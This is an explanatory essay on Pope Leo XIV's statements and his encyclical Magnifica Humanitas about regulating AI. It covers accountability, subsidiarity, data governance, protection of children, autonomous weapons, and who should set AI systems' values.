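# Pope Leo XIV on the ethical governance and regulation of AI

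## What did Leo XIV ask for in 2025, and on what principles?

Pope Leo XIV, born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago, has led the Catholic Church since 8 May 2025. The Vatican's page for Leo XIV (2025) lists him as the 267th pope, and he is the first from the United States. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a theme of his papacy in its first week. He holds that governments should regulate AI, that the people who make and use it must answer for its effects, and that countries need to coordinate their rules. He makes this case most fully in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or papal letter of high teaching authority. In 2025 he made it piecemeal, in short messages and speeches to executives, legislators, diplomats, software developers and people who work in child protection.

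### The name Leo and the inheritance from Francis

Two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals why he had chosen his name. He said in his *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (2025) that he had several reasons, but the main one was Leo XIII, who addressed the social upheaval of the first great industrial revolution in the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891). He told them that AI belonged to another industrial revolution, with new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

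*Rerum Novarum* is a relevant precedent for governance because it was a letter about economic power. In it, Leo XIII defended private property but tied it to a social purpose. He also affirmed a right to a fair wage and backed workers' associations. Some objected that the Church should keep to the message of eternal life. As Leo XIV retells it, Leo XIII answered that nobody can preach the Gospel and overlook people's concrete lives. The letter began the body of Church teaching on society, economy and politics known as Catholic social teaching, which Leo XIV calls Social Doctrine.

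Leo's immediate predecessor, Pope Francis, who died in April 2025, had asked states to adopt a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the January 2024 World Day of Peace. In June 2024 he told G7 leaders that AI was above all a tool.

Francis also approved *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued on 28 January 2025. According to the commentary *AI and the Vatican*, many earlier notes from the doctrine department were meant to correct doctrinal errors, but this one was not. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a text also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of several years of statements on AI by the pope and Vatican bodies.

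The note contains most of the reasoning about responsibility that Leo later used. On this view, only humans are moral agents, because only they choose freely and accept the consequences, so people must answer for what an AI system does. This is difficult with deep neural networks because their workings are hard to trace and some results become evident only in the medium or long term. The Vatican departments therefore concluded that regulation should hold every legal entity accountable for its use of AI and for all the consequences, while the people who make a decision with AI's help remain ultimately responsible for it. The departments also objected to a few companies' power over the main AI applications and wanted regulators to watch for overreach in surveillance.

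### What authority these texts carry

A message is a written text that the pope sends to an event or publishes for an occasion. An address is a speech to a particular audience. An encyclical is a letter to the whole Church, and often to everyone of goodwill, that develops a pope's teaching at length. All three can express a pope's ordinary teaching, so they differ mainly in weight. The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, told Catholics in its constitution *Lumen Gentium* to judge that weight by the character of the document, how often the pope repeats a point and his manner of speaking. A greeting to a conference therefore ranks well below an encyclical, but a claim that Leo repeated to one audience after another counts for more than any single greeting.

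Even an encyclical leaves policy details open. Leo XIV writes that Social Doctrine is neither a handbook of norms nor a substitute for the work of politics, and he recalls Francis's view that the Church claims no definitive opinion on many specific questions. A Catholic legislator could therefore accept everything Leo teaches about human dignity and still vote against a particular licensing scheme for AI models.

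None of these texts has legal force over any government or company, but the pope does have access to governments. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Pope Leo wades into business regulation*, a report for *Fortune*, cites the Catholic studies professor Daniel Rober, who observes that the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, often lobbies foreign governments. It can do so through its embassies. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) reported in *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace, hope* (2025) that Leo planned to hand signed copies of his message for the 2026 World Day of Peace to visiting heads of state, and that Vatican ambassadors were to take it to the governments where they serve.

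### Four principles behind the requests

Leo's requests rest on four principles of Catholic social teaching that predate his papacy. He did not work out how they apply to AI until his 2026 encyclical.

The *common good* is the set of social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment, as distinct from the sum of private interests. Trust in what people see and hear is one such condition. A deepfake, a false recording or image made with AI, may profit its maker while weakening that trust for everybody. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican departments called for careful regulation of AI-generated falsehoods.

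*Subsidiarity* means that higher authorities should support, not replace, the people and bodies closest to a decision. Earlier popes applied it mainly to the state. Leo XIV argues that in digital life, large technology companies are the highest level of authority. If a local shop depends on a platform for customers, the platform would breach the principle by changing the rules that decide what users see without offering an explanation or an appeal.

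According to the principle of the *universal destination of goods*, the world's goods are meant for everyone, so private property is legitimate but subordinate to that purpose. Leo extends this principle from land and water to patents, algorithms, platforms and data. If a few firms hold the data that useful AI depends on and share none of it, their ownership may be lawful but still violate the principle.

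*Solidarity* means recognising that each person's future depends on others' and committing to act on that. Data centre planners would do so by counting the energy and water the site takes from its neighbours and later generations, as well as the revenue it brings in.

Leo treats subsidiarity and solidarity as correctives to each other. He writes that subsidiarity without solidarity shrinks to the defence of particular interests, and that solidarity without subsidiarity becomes a kind of welfare that fosters no responsibility. For AI, the two principles together seem to rule out both letting each firm set its own rules and letting a single distant authority decide everything.

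### Executives, legislators and diplomats: June and July 2025

Leo's first extended text on AI governance was addressed to the industry. The second annual Rome conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance met on 19 and 20 June, and spent its second day in the Vatican's Apostolic Palace. Speakers came from companies including Google, IBM, Anthropic, Palantir and Cohere, according to the USCCB's *Pope: Intelligence is seeking life's true meaning*. In his *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference* (2025), dated 17 June, Leo asked them to judge AI by one "superior ethical criterion": whether it serves the integral development of the person and of society. He meant material, intellectual and spiritual well-being, and respect for the cultural diversity of the world's peoples. He also said that any adequate ethical framework for governing AI has to start from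 what is distinctive about human beings.

That is a criterion for evaluation, and Leo attached no rule to it. He did not ask the executives for audits, disclosures or limits, and he did not mention legislation. He was also vague about where responsibility lies. Following Francis, he described AI as a tool and wrote that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. Taken alone, that sentence could help a developer blame customers for harm. The Vatican departments are stricter in *Antiqua et Nova*, which Leo cited in the same message. They hold that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers and owners as well as their users and regulators.

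On 21 June, Leo addressed legislators at a gathering of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, attended by delegations from 68 countries. His *Audience with Members of Parliament* (2025) covered the common good, religious freedom and AI. On AI, he said that politics "cannot ignore a challenge of this magnitude". He accepted that AI would be a great help to society, but said its use must not undermine the dignity and fundamental freedoms of the person.

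In the more distinctive part of the speech, Leo proposed natural law as a basis on which a parliament of believers and unbelievers could legislate. Natural law is the idea that reason can find moral norms in human nature without the help of revelation. Leo quoted Cicero, a pre-Christian author, to show that the idea does not depend on the Church, and he recommended it as a compass for legislators on ethical questions that touch personal life and privacy. He also invoked the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The declaration is easier for a secular parliament to use, since many constitutions and treaties already build on it, whereas philosophers dispute whether natural law exists and what it requires. Neither settles detailed regulatory questions, such as how long a company may keep a child's chat records.

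Leo also did not comment on pending bills. In May, the US House of Representatives had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in reporting on the Rome conference. Leo took no position on it in either June text.

Leo XIV first called openly for regulation in July 2025, in a message to the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for communication technologies) organised the summit, held from 8 to 11 July, with the Swiss government and some 40 UN agencies. Vatican City State (2025) reported that the message reached participants on the summit's AI Governance Day. According to Glatz (2025), Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative to UN agencies in Geneva, read it aloud. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, who as Secretary of State is the pope's chief diplomat,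 signed it on Leo's behalf, so it is an official statement of the pope's position.

In *Message of the Holy Father, signed by the Cardinal Secretary of State*, Parolin (2025) wrote that AI needs "regulatory frameworks centered on the human person", and that these must look beyond utility and efficiency. He encouraged the participants to establish "a coordinated local and global governance of AI" based on human dignity and fundamental freedoms. He also wrote that responsibility for ethical use begins with those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems, and that users share in it. Starting with developers, managers and overseers closes a gap in Leo's remark about tools three weeks earlier.

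That sentence on responsibility follows *Antiqua et Nova* almost word for word, which shows how directly Leo adopted the policy of Francis's last months. Parolin's version differs from the original in two places. *Antiqua et Nova* states that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, and Parolin dropped "currently", which turned a remark about the technology of early 2025 into a permanent claim. He also left out the demand that regulation hold all legal entities accountable, with safeguards for transparency and privacy, so diplomats in Geneva received a more general request than the one the Vatican had published in January.

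### Builders, children and the common good: November and December 2025

The Builders AI Forum met on 6 and 7 November at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome to support AI products that serve the Church's mission. In the *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the "Builders AI Forum 2025"*, Leo told them that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity" and asked builders of AI to make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work. He did not ask for regulation. If a design expresses a view of human beings, its makers cannot claim that it is a neutral tool, however people later use it. The June message had not settled this point.

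A week later he made his most specific legal request of the year. On 13 November, *America* magazine reported, he met academics, AI experts and child-protection professionals from a conference on the dignity of minors in the age of AI, sponsored by Telefono Azzurro, an Italian hotline for children. Children and adolescents are particularly vulnerable, Leo said in the Vatican's *Audience with participants in the Conference "The Dignity of Children and Adolescents"* (2025), because algorithms can influence their decisions and preferences. He said governments and international organisations were responsible for designing and implementing policies to protect minors, including updates to existing data protection laws and ethical standards for developing and using AI. He also wanted tools to monitor and guide young people's interactions with AI.

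Leo then said that drafting and enforcing guidelines is important but "not enough", and that adults need training and support so that they can teach children about the risks day by day. This is subsidiarity in practice, though he did not use the word, because the state sets the protections while families and schools provide the teaching that a statute cannot.

On 5 December, Leo received a Vatican foundation and an alliance of Catholic research universities that had just published joint research on AI. In the *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference* (2025), he asked how people can ensure that AI serves the common good and does not merely concentrate wealth and power in the hands of a few. He began by rejecting the "paralyzing idea" that AI follows an inevitable path, which he said was eroding people's confidence in their ability to direct it. A society that accepts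 this idea has no reason to regulate AI, so the argument for governance depends on rejecting it. Leo called for joint action by politics, business, finance, education, citizens and religious communities, and for a process in which even the humblest are heard. He did not assign a specific task to any of these groups.

The last text of the year, released on 18 December, was *Peace be with you all* (2025), Leo's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026. Its passage on AI in war, quoted in GMA News's *Pope Leo warns over use of AI in the military*, describes a growing tendency among political and military leaders to shirk responsibility as they leave decisions about life and death to machines. Parolin had told developers and users in July that a person who delegates a decision to a machine still answers for it, and Leo's complaint applies the same principle to commanders. The call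 for regulation came from Cardinal Michael Czerny, who said when presenting the message to the press that societies need to learn to regulate technological advances with a view to human dignity and greater justice.

### What was settled by December 2025, and what was not

By the end of 2025, Leo had taken two firm positions. He wanted regulation that takes the human person as its measure, which he called for through Parolin to the UN agencies and in person on behalf of children. He also held that responsibility for AI systems starts with those who make and run them and extends to those who use them. The second position has stronger support by the standard of *Lumen Gentium*, since Leo returned to responsibility when addressing diplomats, developers and researchers, and again in the peace message.

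Leo did not say how to divide that responsibility. If a hospital relies on a diagnostic model that misses a tumour, the developer and the hospital are both responsible on his account, but he did not specify how much responsibility each bears, what standard of proof applies or where the patient could bring a claim. He also did not say whether companies should face binding duties or voluntary standards, who should inspect their systems, or what should happen to a firm that refuses to comply.

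Leo was no clearer about which institutions should govern AI. "Coordinated local and global governance" could describe a new UN agency, a treaty, or regular meetings between national regulators, which would differ greatly in their power over a large AI company. Leo did not repeat Francis's call for a binding treaty in any of his texts on AI from June to 5 December. He also did not name subsidiarity or the universal destination of goods in those texts, although these are the two principles that most directly affect who decides about AI and who owns it. He first applied both at length to algorithms, platforms and data in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

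## Who does he think should govern AI?

Leo wants several bodies to share responsibility for governing AI. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, he calls for technology companies to submit to outside checks and for states and transnational bodies to write fair rules. He also wants local communities and associations to help set standards, and more effective international institutions to look after the interests that all countries share.

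### Companies as the highest level

Leo observes early in the encyclical that technological power is now mostly private, and in paragraph 95 he says again that it often exceeds the power of governments. If he is right, subsidiarity needs to limit private power as well as the state. Pope Pius XI, who gave the principle its classic form in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), called it an injustice for a larger association to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Catholics have often quoted that line against governments that absorb schools, charities or family businesses.

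Leo therefore puts large technology companies at the "highest level" in paragraph 71. A hospital might build its triage around one firm's AI model, and the firm might then withdraw the model or change how it behaves. Doctors would have to rearrange their work because of a decision they had no part in, and the health ministry might hear of it only later. In Pius XI's day, usually only a public authority could impose such a change on many institutions at once.

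In paragraph 72, Leo concludes that companies with this kind of power must accept independent checks, transparency and recourse (a way for people to contest decisions that affect them), and that states and transnational bodies must set fair rules. On this account, regulation protects subsidiarity. A free-market reader could argue instead that the state should leave companies alone because they are private associations. Leo's reasoning allows the reply that Pius XI wanted to protect small bodies from large ones, and that a firm setting terms for millions of people is a large one.

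*A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the encyclical, notes that the Vatican had already invoked subsidiarity for AI in January 2025, when *Antiqua et Nova* called for regulatory decisions at multiple levels of society. Leo added the companies to those levels and treated them as the highest.

That step is open to challenge. Leo's "highest level" is better read as a description of who has power in practice than as a claim that companies rightfully sit at the top. Under the principle, the highest level has a duty of support, and no constitution assigns that duty to a software company. The other reading would have Leo granting companies a public authority that nobody conferred on them. Paragraph 72 rules that out, because it leaves rule-making to states and transnational bodies.

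People can leave a company more easily than they can leave a country. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can open another within a minute, so comparing the company to a state seems strained. The comparison is much stronger for a hospital, which may need a year and a new budget to switch suppliers. A regulator who took Leo's argument seriously would therefore have to consider how dependent people are on a firm, as well as how large it is.

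### Communities that help to write the standards

In paragraphs 108 and 109, Leo says local communities and associations should help set standards for AI, not merely oversee systems that others have already designed. Being consulted early gives people much more influence. If a school authority consults parents and teachers after it has bought an AI tutor, they can report mistakes and ask for a filter. If it consults them beforehand, they can say which pupil data the tutor may keep, how many errors are tolerable in a history lesson and when a teacher has to step in.

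This follows from Leo's statement to software developers in November 2025 that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity. People who don't help design a product have no part in those choices, even if they monitor it well.

It is less clear how far such participation can reach. A town can decide how its schools use a model, but a handful of general-purpose models serve users all over the world, and thousands of towns, unions and parishes cannot each set the terms on which a developer trains one. They would need representatives, and somebody would have to choose them and pay for technical advice. Without that advice, the companies' engineers would know far more than the representatives, who could sit on a standards committee but have little influence over the standard.

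### A weakened international order

Subsidiarity also gives a reason to move some decisions to a higher level. A small country may have no engineers who can examine a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) and no way to make a foreign company open its records. That country is the smaller body compared with the company, so it needs help from a larger body. Leo calls for more effective institutions in paragraph 64, which he later cited when he spoke of protecting the global common good.

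In paragraph 201, Leo acknowledges a weakening of multilateralism, or cooperation among many states through shared rules and institutions. In paragraph 226, he supports the United Nations but says that it needs "profound reforms". He wants to repair the existing system rather than bypass it.

Earlier popes went further in describing the goal. John XXIII argued in *Pacem in Terris* (1963) that worldwide problems require a public authority with worldwide reach, and Benedict XVI called for a true world political authority in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009). No such authority has been created, and the UN's rules make reform difficult. Amending its Charter requires ratification by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, are both permanent members, so either country could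 block an amendment that gave the UN power over its companies.

Leo made his case to UN bodies twice in 2026. In July he again sent a message to the AI for Good summit through Cardinal Parolin, this time describing how the encyclical came about. According to The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, Leo had listened to people who work with AI, and was also moved to write by "troubling accounts" of possible misuse of algorithms and the loss of human agency in critical areas. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* emphasised the Holy See's support for international cooperation. Dialogue is a modest request that governments can welcome without giving anything up.

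In a speech on 25 September at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, Leo warned about the risks of AI separated from ethics, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV defiende en la UNESCO la vida desde el vientre materno* (2026). On 21 August, he told lawmakers in the International Catholic Legislators Network that their theme for the year, human dignity and the control of AI, was "one of the defining questions of our age" (Leo XIV, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026).

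### The address of 30 October 2026

Leo made his most direct statement about institutions to a group of AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) named two co-sponsors: the Pontifical Academy for Life, which is the Vatican's bioethics think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 the institute organised a widely signed open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

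In *Report from the Vatican*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) described a small private meeting earlier that day. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, suggested what the Vatican's AI commission might propose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the current path of AI is untenable, and Valérie Pisano argued that people wrongly think it is inevitable. Marcus agreed with all three. Leo was speaking to people who already doubted the industry's direction, so the meeting is poor evidence of how those who build the largest models would receive his proposals.

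Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told his visitors they seemed to share some unease. He said people recognise the direction they should take with AI but are not doing enough to move forward. He recalled Francis's warning to the G7 that nobody should ever leave it to a machine to take a human life, and then offered five considerations, most with references to the encyclical.

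He began by saying that the future of AI is not predetermined. Human beings develop it, so they are responsible for guiding its applications, changing them and, when necessary, rejecting them. He wanted people to ask what purpose AI should serve before asking what it can do. He said that those who see only a race to be won may forget the people left behind. He preferred a reliable system that serves people to an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

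His second point was that machines are tools, not persons. He quoted his encyclical's statement that AI systems do not undergo experiences, have no body and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He concluded that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people "to confront a faceless entity". This legal concern does not depend on whether AI systems have experiences. If a court could hold software liable, the company behind it might give the software few assets and keep its own out of the victim's reach.

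Leo then said that people must never delegate decisions that affect human life, freedom and the use of force, which must remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. His examples were a border control database and, in the English text that Marcus quotes, a "target list". The Vatican's Italian version has a list of suspects instead, which extends the warning from warfare to ordinary policing. For the same reason, he repeated that people must "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from military, commercial and geopolitical competition for dominance. He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

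The fourth consideration was the common good. He said that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including care, knowledge, tools and opportunities. He also said that AI should not serve only a privileged few, and that its development should foster participation "at various levels of the global community". This summarizes the encyclical's argument about subsidiarity and solidarity, for which he cited paragraphs 71 and 72.

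Leo ended with institutions, which he called "perhaps the most urgent" challenge. He said that many of the ethical principles are already known and that people now need institutions, above all effective international ones, that can put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people can examine decisions about developing and using AI, challenge them when necessary and obtain a remedy for harm. The Associated Press dropped the "perhaps" and reported that the task was to "identify" such institutions. Leo himself did not say whether suitable ones already exist or governments have to create them.

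The claim that the principles are known is only partly convincing. Governments and companies endorse fairness, safety and human oversight in very similar words, but they disagree when such principles conflict, for example when a police force says a less transparent system catches more criminals. An institution would have to settle these conflicts, and its members would have the same disagreements.

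### A treaty, or only a direction?

Francis had asked for a binding international treaty on AI. First Things' *Why the Catholic Church's Voice on AI Could Be the Most Consequential* treats that request as a use of the Vatican's considerable power to bring people together. Leo did not repeat the request in his five considerations on 30 October. The closest he came was encouraging a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which are only one class of AI systems. He also named no institution to oversee AI that day. The encyclical is more specific in backing the UN, but general support for the UN does not settle whether a new agency, an existing one or a conference of governments should oversee AI.

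There is a case for Leo's decision not to name a treaty or agency. A ban on a type of weapon can be fairly simple to define, whereas a general AI treaty would have to specify which systems it covers, who may inspect them and what happens to a state that refuses. Leo regards such details as the work of politics. The Holy See can do more than urge others to act, however. It can join treaties in its own right, and in 2017 it was among the first to ratify the UN treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. Without a specific proposal from Leo, governments that agree with him have no agreement to sign.

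### What the Vatican's own commission does

Leo has created one institution for AI, the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he approved in May 2026. It does not govern anyone outside the Vatican. Dicasteries are Vatican departments, and the constitution of the Vatican's administration lets their heads set up a joint commission when a subject falls to several of them (Aleteia, 2026). Fortune (2026) called the commission the first single body to formally coordinate the Church's work on AI.

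Four departments and three academies belong to the commission, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV*. The departments deal with doctrine, culture and education, communication, and human development, and the academies with life, sciences and social sciences. The human development department coordinates the commission for the first year and has entrusted the work to Cardinal Michael Czerny, the department's former head. After that, the role may rotate in renewable one-year terms, and the pope will decide which body takes over.

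The coordinator's formal duty is to help the members cooperate and share information about their AI projects, including policies on the use of AI within the Holy See. The commission is also to keep in touch with experts, support local churches and watch for dangers to people's rights. It has no power to license a model, inspect a company or hear a complaint. The Secretariat of State, which conducts the Holy See's diplomacy, is only an observer, so the commission is not an obvious place to prepare a treaty.

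The commission's first meeting, on 17 June, was mainly about internal matters. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) listed possible first steps: mapping existing initiatives, collecting themes from the members and working on guidelines for AI within the Holy See. The meeting on 30 October let the commission engage with outside experts, and Tegmark's recommendations suggest that some of them hope the commission will make proposals to the wider world.

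### Can this arrangement work?

Local and global authority are compatible if they deal with different questions. An international body could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because a failure anywhere endangers everyone and few countries can run the test. A school district could decide whether eight-year-olds should use the same model. John XXIII applied subsidiarity to his proposed world authority by leaving to states whatever they could handle themselves.

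The division doesn't settle who decides when both levels have a claim to the same question. Suppose a global standard permits live facial recognition with safeguards, but a city wants to forbid it. Or suppose the standard protects political speech, but a local majority wants an AI system to suppress it. Subsidiarity favours the local side in both cases. But Leo also holds that human dignity and fundamental freedoms limit what any authority may do, including a local one, which would support the city's ban and rule out the censorship. Some body still has to decide which freedoms count as fundamental, and on a global question that body would probably be far from the people concerned.

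A more serious difficulty is that institutions form slowly and AI changes quickly. Twelve years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, while AI developers now release new models every few months. Even the Vatican's commission, whose members all answer to the pope, planned to define its way of working "gradually". Leo's best reply is his first point of 30 October, that the pace of AI is a human choice. If so, people can slow the technology down as well as speed the institutions up, and his preference for reliable systems over powerful ones gives them a reason to slow it down. This works only if the main competitors slow down together, since a company or country that acts alone may lose its place to a rival. That coordination requires some of the international trust that Leo says has weakened.

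Even well-designed rules may fail against companies with the money to get round them. A week before the encyclical appeared, Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, predicted in the USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* that profit-driven technology giants would manipulate and bypass any ethical code. He also asked who had abided by the many charters of human rights. His prediction supports Leo's demand for independent oversight and remedies, because a code without them relies on the goodwill of the firms it is meant to restrain. His question about charters is also a reason not to place too much hope in another international declaration.

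In paragraph 218, Leo speaks of a "healthy realism". Applied to AI, this would mean not waiting for a reformed UN before taking other steps. National regulators can demand independent checks now, associations can press for a place in setting standards, and governments can negotiate narrow agreements, such as a weapons ban, while broader ones remain out of reach. Each of these steps is possible under present law in many countries, but none would bind a developer in a country that declined to take part.

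## What does he ask of lawmakers, companies and developers?

Leo wants states to write some of his demands into law. He addresses others to companies, which could act on them before the law requires it, and leaves a few to the conscience of developers. Most of these demands are in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is much more specific than his 2025 messages.

### Laws that say who must answer

In paragraph 104, Leo says that AI is not morally neutral, which suggests that regulators should do more than punish misuse. Developers choose the data a system learns from, the goal it pursues and the errors they will tolerate, and those choices can favour some people over others before anyone uses the system. Suppose a city buys software that ranks families for visits by social workers. If the software's engineers treat every past police call as a sign of danger, it will rank families from heavily policed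 districts higher, however conscientious the social workers are. Marcus records that Leo cited this paragraph in October 2026 when he said that people must sometimes reject an application of AI.

In paragraph 105, Leo writes that accountability requires people to be able to identify who answers for a decision, and to have that decision justified, monitored, challenged and, if it did harm, put right. Suppose a benefits office refuses a disability claim on an AI system's advice. The claimant would need the name of the responsible official and a reason that the official can defend. An auditor would need records of many cases to check whether the system turns down people with mental illness more often than others. The claimant would also need an appeal to someone with the power to reverse the refusal and pay the arrears. An office that provided most of this could still fail the claimant, because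 an appeal is of little use to someone who cannot find out the reason for the refusal.

Justification is the hardest part to supply. The Vatican departments had already conceded in *Antiqua et Nova* that the workings of deep neural networks are hard to trace. A legislature could bar such systems from decisions that require reasons, or it could let officials rely on a system's tested record if they can defend each decision with their own reasons. The first rule would prevent public agencies from using many of the most capable models for these decisions.

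In paragraph 106, Leo calls for legal frameworks and independent oversight, and says that slower adoption is sometimes necessary. A government could slow adoption without slowing research, for example by keeping AI out of sentencing for five years while its universities continued to study the same models. But if a hospital waits a year to adopt a good diagnostic tool, some patients will learn of their cancer too late. The case for waiting is strongest where people cannot opt out and officials cannot easily undo a mistake, and weakest where the human alternative is already poor.

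Leo presented these demands to politicians on 21 August 2026 in an address to the International Catholic Legislators Network. The network was founded in 2010 and offers Christians in public office religious formation, expert teaching and contact with their peers, according to Arocho Esteves (2026) in *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers*. Leo told its members that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy, ensure transparency and make sure new technologies strengthen democratic institutions. Quoting paragraph 106, he added that AI requires informed users and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility".

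In the address, Leo XIV also warned that poorer nations may come to depend on richer ones for AI, and that innovation could then become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". A poor country's parliament could respond by insisting, when it buys AI for schools or clinics, that it can keep its data and change supplier. This might do more than a privacy law, which cannot fix the dependence.

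### Data and children

Leo wants the law to regulate data as a shared good (paragraph 108), which follows from the universal destination of goods. Sharing data is easier to justify than sharing land, because a hospital that lets researchers study its scans still has the scans. But unlike land, a medical record cannot be taken back once it has leaked, so treating data as a shared good cannot mean publishing everything. In August, Leo also asked legislators to preserve privacy.

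Open access might not spread the benefits, because if a health ministry released its records to everyone, the companies with the most computing power would probably gain the most. A public trustee that sets conditions for using the records, such as a low price for any medical product developed from them, seems closer to what Leo has in mind. Legislators would still have to decide who appoints the trustee and whether patients may withhold their own records.

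To protect children, Leo asks in paragraph 142 for age limits and provider liability. In November 2025 he had asked governments to update data protection laws and ethical standards. Liability is a stronger demand because it lets an injured family sue the provider and puts the cost of a dangerous product on the party best able to change it. Parents rarely see a chatbot's replies to their child, but the provider can test for harmful replies and alter the model.

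Age limits and liability both have drawbacks. To keep out children, a provider has to check the age of adults too, and collecting identity documents to do so creates a new privacy risk. That risk would be smaller if a third party confirmed only that a user is over the age limit. Under liability rules, a family may find it very hard to prove that months of conversation with a chatbot caused a teenager's breakdown. But if courts made the proof too easy, cautious providers might exclude minors from useful services such as tutoring.

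### Weapons and decisions about life

In paragraphs 199 and 200, Leo sets requirements for AI in war. Decisions must be traceable, humans must keep control over lethal force, and states need a shared international framework.

To make a strike traceable, an army would have to record what data the system received, what it recommended, and who approved the attack and when. If a missile then hit a wedding party, investigators could find out whether the fault lay with the intelligence, the software or the officer. Even with these records, an officer who approves a target every few seconds is only nominally in charge, because there is no time to question the recommendation.

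Military planners can object that some defences have to react faster than any person can. That is a good argument for letting a machine shoot down an incoming rocket, since Leo's requirement concerns lethal force and the rocket has nobody on board, but a weaker one for letting the machine fire back at the crew that launched it. The need for speed also explains why Leo wants an international framework, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. States would find it difficult to verify compliance, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software requires human approval to fire.

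Leo applies the same concern outside the armed forces. On 28 August 2026 he told the International Institute of Administrative Sciences that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" and called this one of today's serious problems, as Hale (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments*.

### Supply chains and design choices

Leo's main request to companies as buyers and employers is for transparency and due diligence in supply chains (paragraph 179). Due diligence means that a company looks for abuses among its suppliers, acts to stop them and reports what it did. An AI model depends on miners, chip factories and data centres, and often on people whom a contractor pays to label data or screen violent material. A developer that deals only with the contractor may never learn what those people earn or have to watch. Under a duty of due diligence, the developer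 could no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

A company could take on this duty now, without waiting for a law. But it would then bear costs that less careful competitors avoid, and a company that investigates itself can choose what to leave unexamined. These are reasons for governments to make the duty compulsory and for outsiders to check the results.

Leo appeals to developers' consciences. In paragraph 111 he repeats his claim, made to software builders in November 2025, that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity. For example, the engineers of a companion chatbot have to decide how it responds when a lonely user says goodnight. If they design it to plead with the user to stay, they are treating a person as a source of usage time. Lawmakers are unlikely to foresee every such choice, so Leo has good reason to address developers directly.

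Conscience alone is a weak safeguard, however. An engineer who objects may have a manager with a growth target to meet and a colleague willing to do the work instead. Legal protection for employees who report dangers would make it easier for engineers to act on Leo's appeal.

### Who decides what counts as moral AI?

In AI research, alignment means making AI systems act according to intended human values or goals. Much of this research concerns whether a system does what its makers intend. In paragraph 107, Leo turns to the makers themselves, arguing that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is.

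Leo accepts the researchers' aim of giving machines good values, but adds a condition about who sets those values. In paragraph 198, just before his requirements for war, he still sees value in instilling sound judgment in AI systems, so he is not dismissing alignment as only a cover for private power.

He seems to argue that a model consulted by hundreds of millions of people influences what they believe and do, so whoever chooses its values has power over them. On this view, anyone with that much power must answer to the public, even if they mean well. A company could therefore train a model to be honest, kind and careful and still lack the standing to have made those choices alone.

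The third step is the most open to dispute, because newspaper editors and novelists also influence millions of readers, and free societies deliberately keep the state away from their choices. One reason to treat a model's character differently is that a model, unlike a novel, can refuse a request, screen a job application or carry out a task. The other reason depends on how concentrated the market is. Leo's condition matters more when a handful of models are far ahead of the rest. If people could choose among fifty equally good models with different values, no single developer would have much power over them, and the condition would matter less.

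There is also a tension with his belief in natural law. Leo does not think a vote can make an act right, so he cannot accept whatever values a public process produces. If a majority wanted a model that demeans a minority, he would have to oppose it in the name of human dignity. He also cannot accept a few people imposing values, even correct ones. In August he told the legislators that oversight should ensure that "no single ideology or interest dictates the values" in AI systems. Applied consistently, that principle would also stop a Catholic company from quietly training a general-purpose model on Church doctrine and offering it to everyone as neutral. Leo's position thus requires both sound values and a legitimate way of choosing them, since either could be present without the other.

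In the same address, Leo quoted paragraph 107 on the need to discuss ethical frameworks openly and subject them to "shared standards of social justice". To meet this condition, developers would first have to publish the values they train for, in enough detail that a reader could predict how a model should handle a hard case. Some already publish such documents. Outside testers would then have to establish whether the model behaves as the document describes, which is itself a problem in alignment research. Who chooses a model's values also makes little difference if developers cannot reliably give it any. Leo's condition therefore depends on the technical work that he says is not enough.

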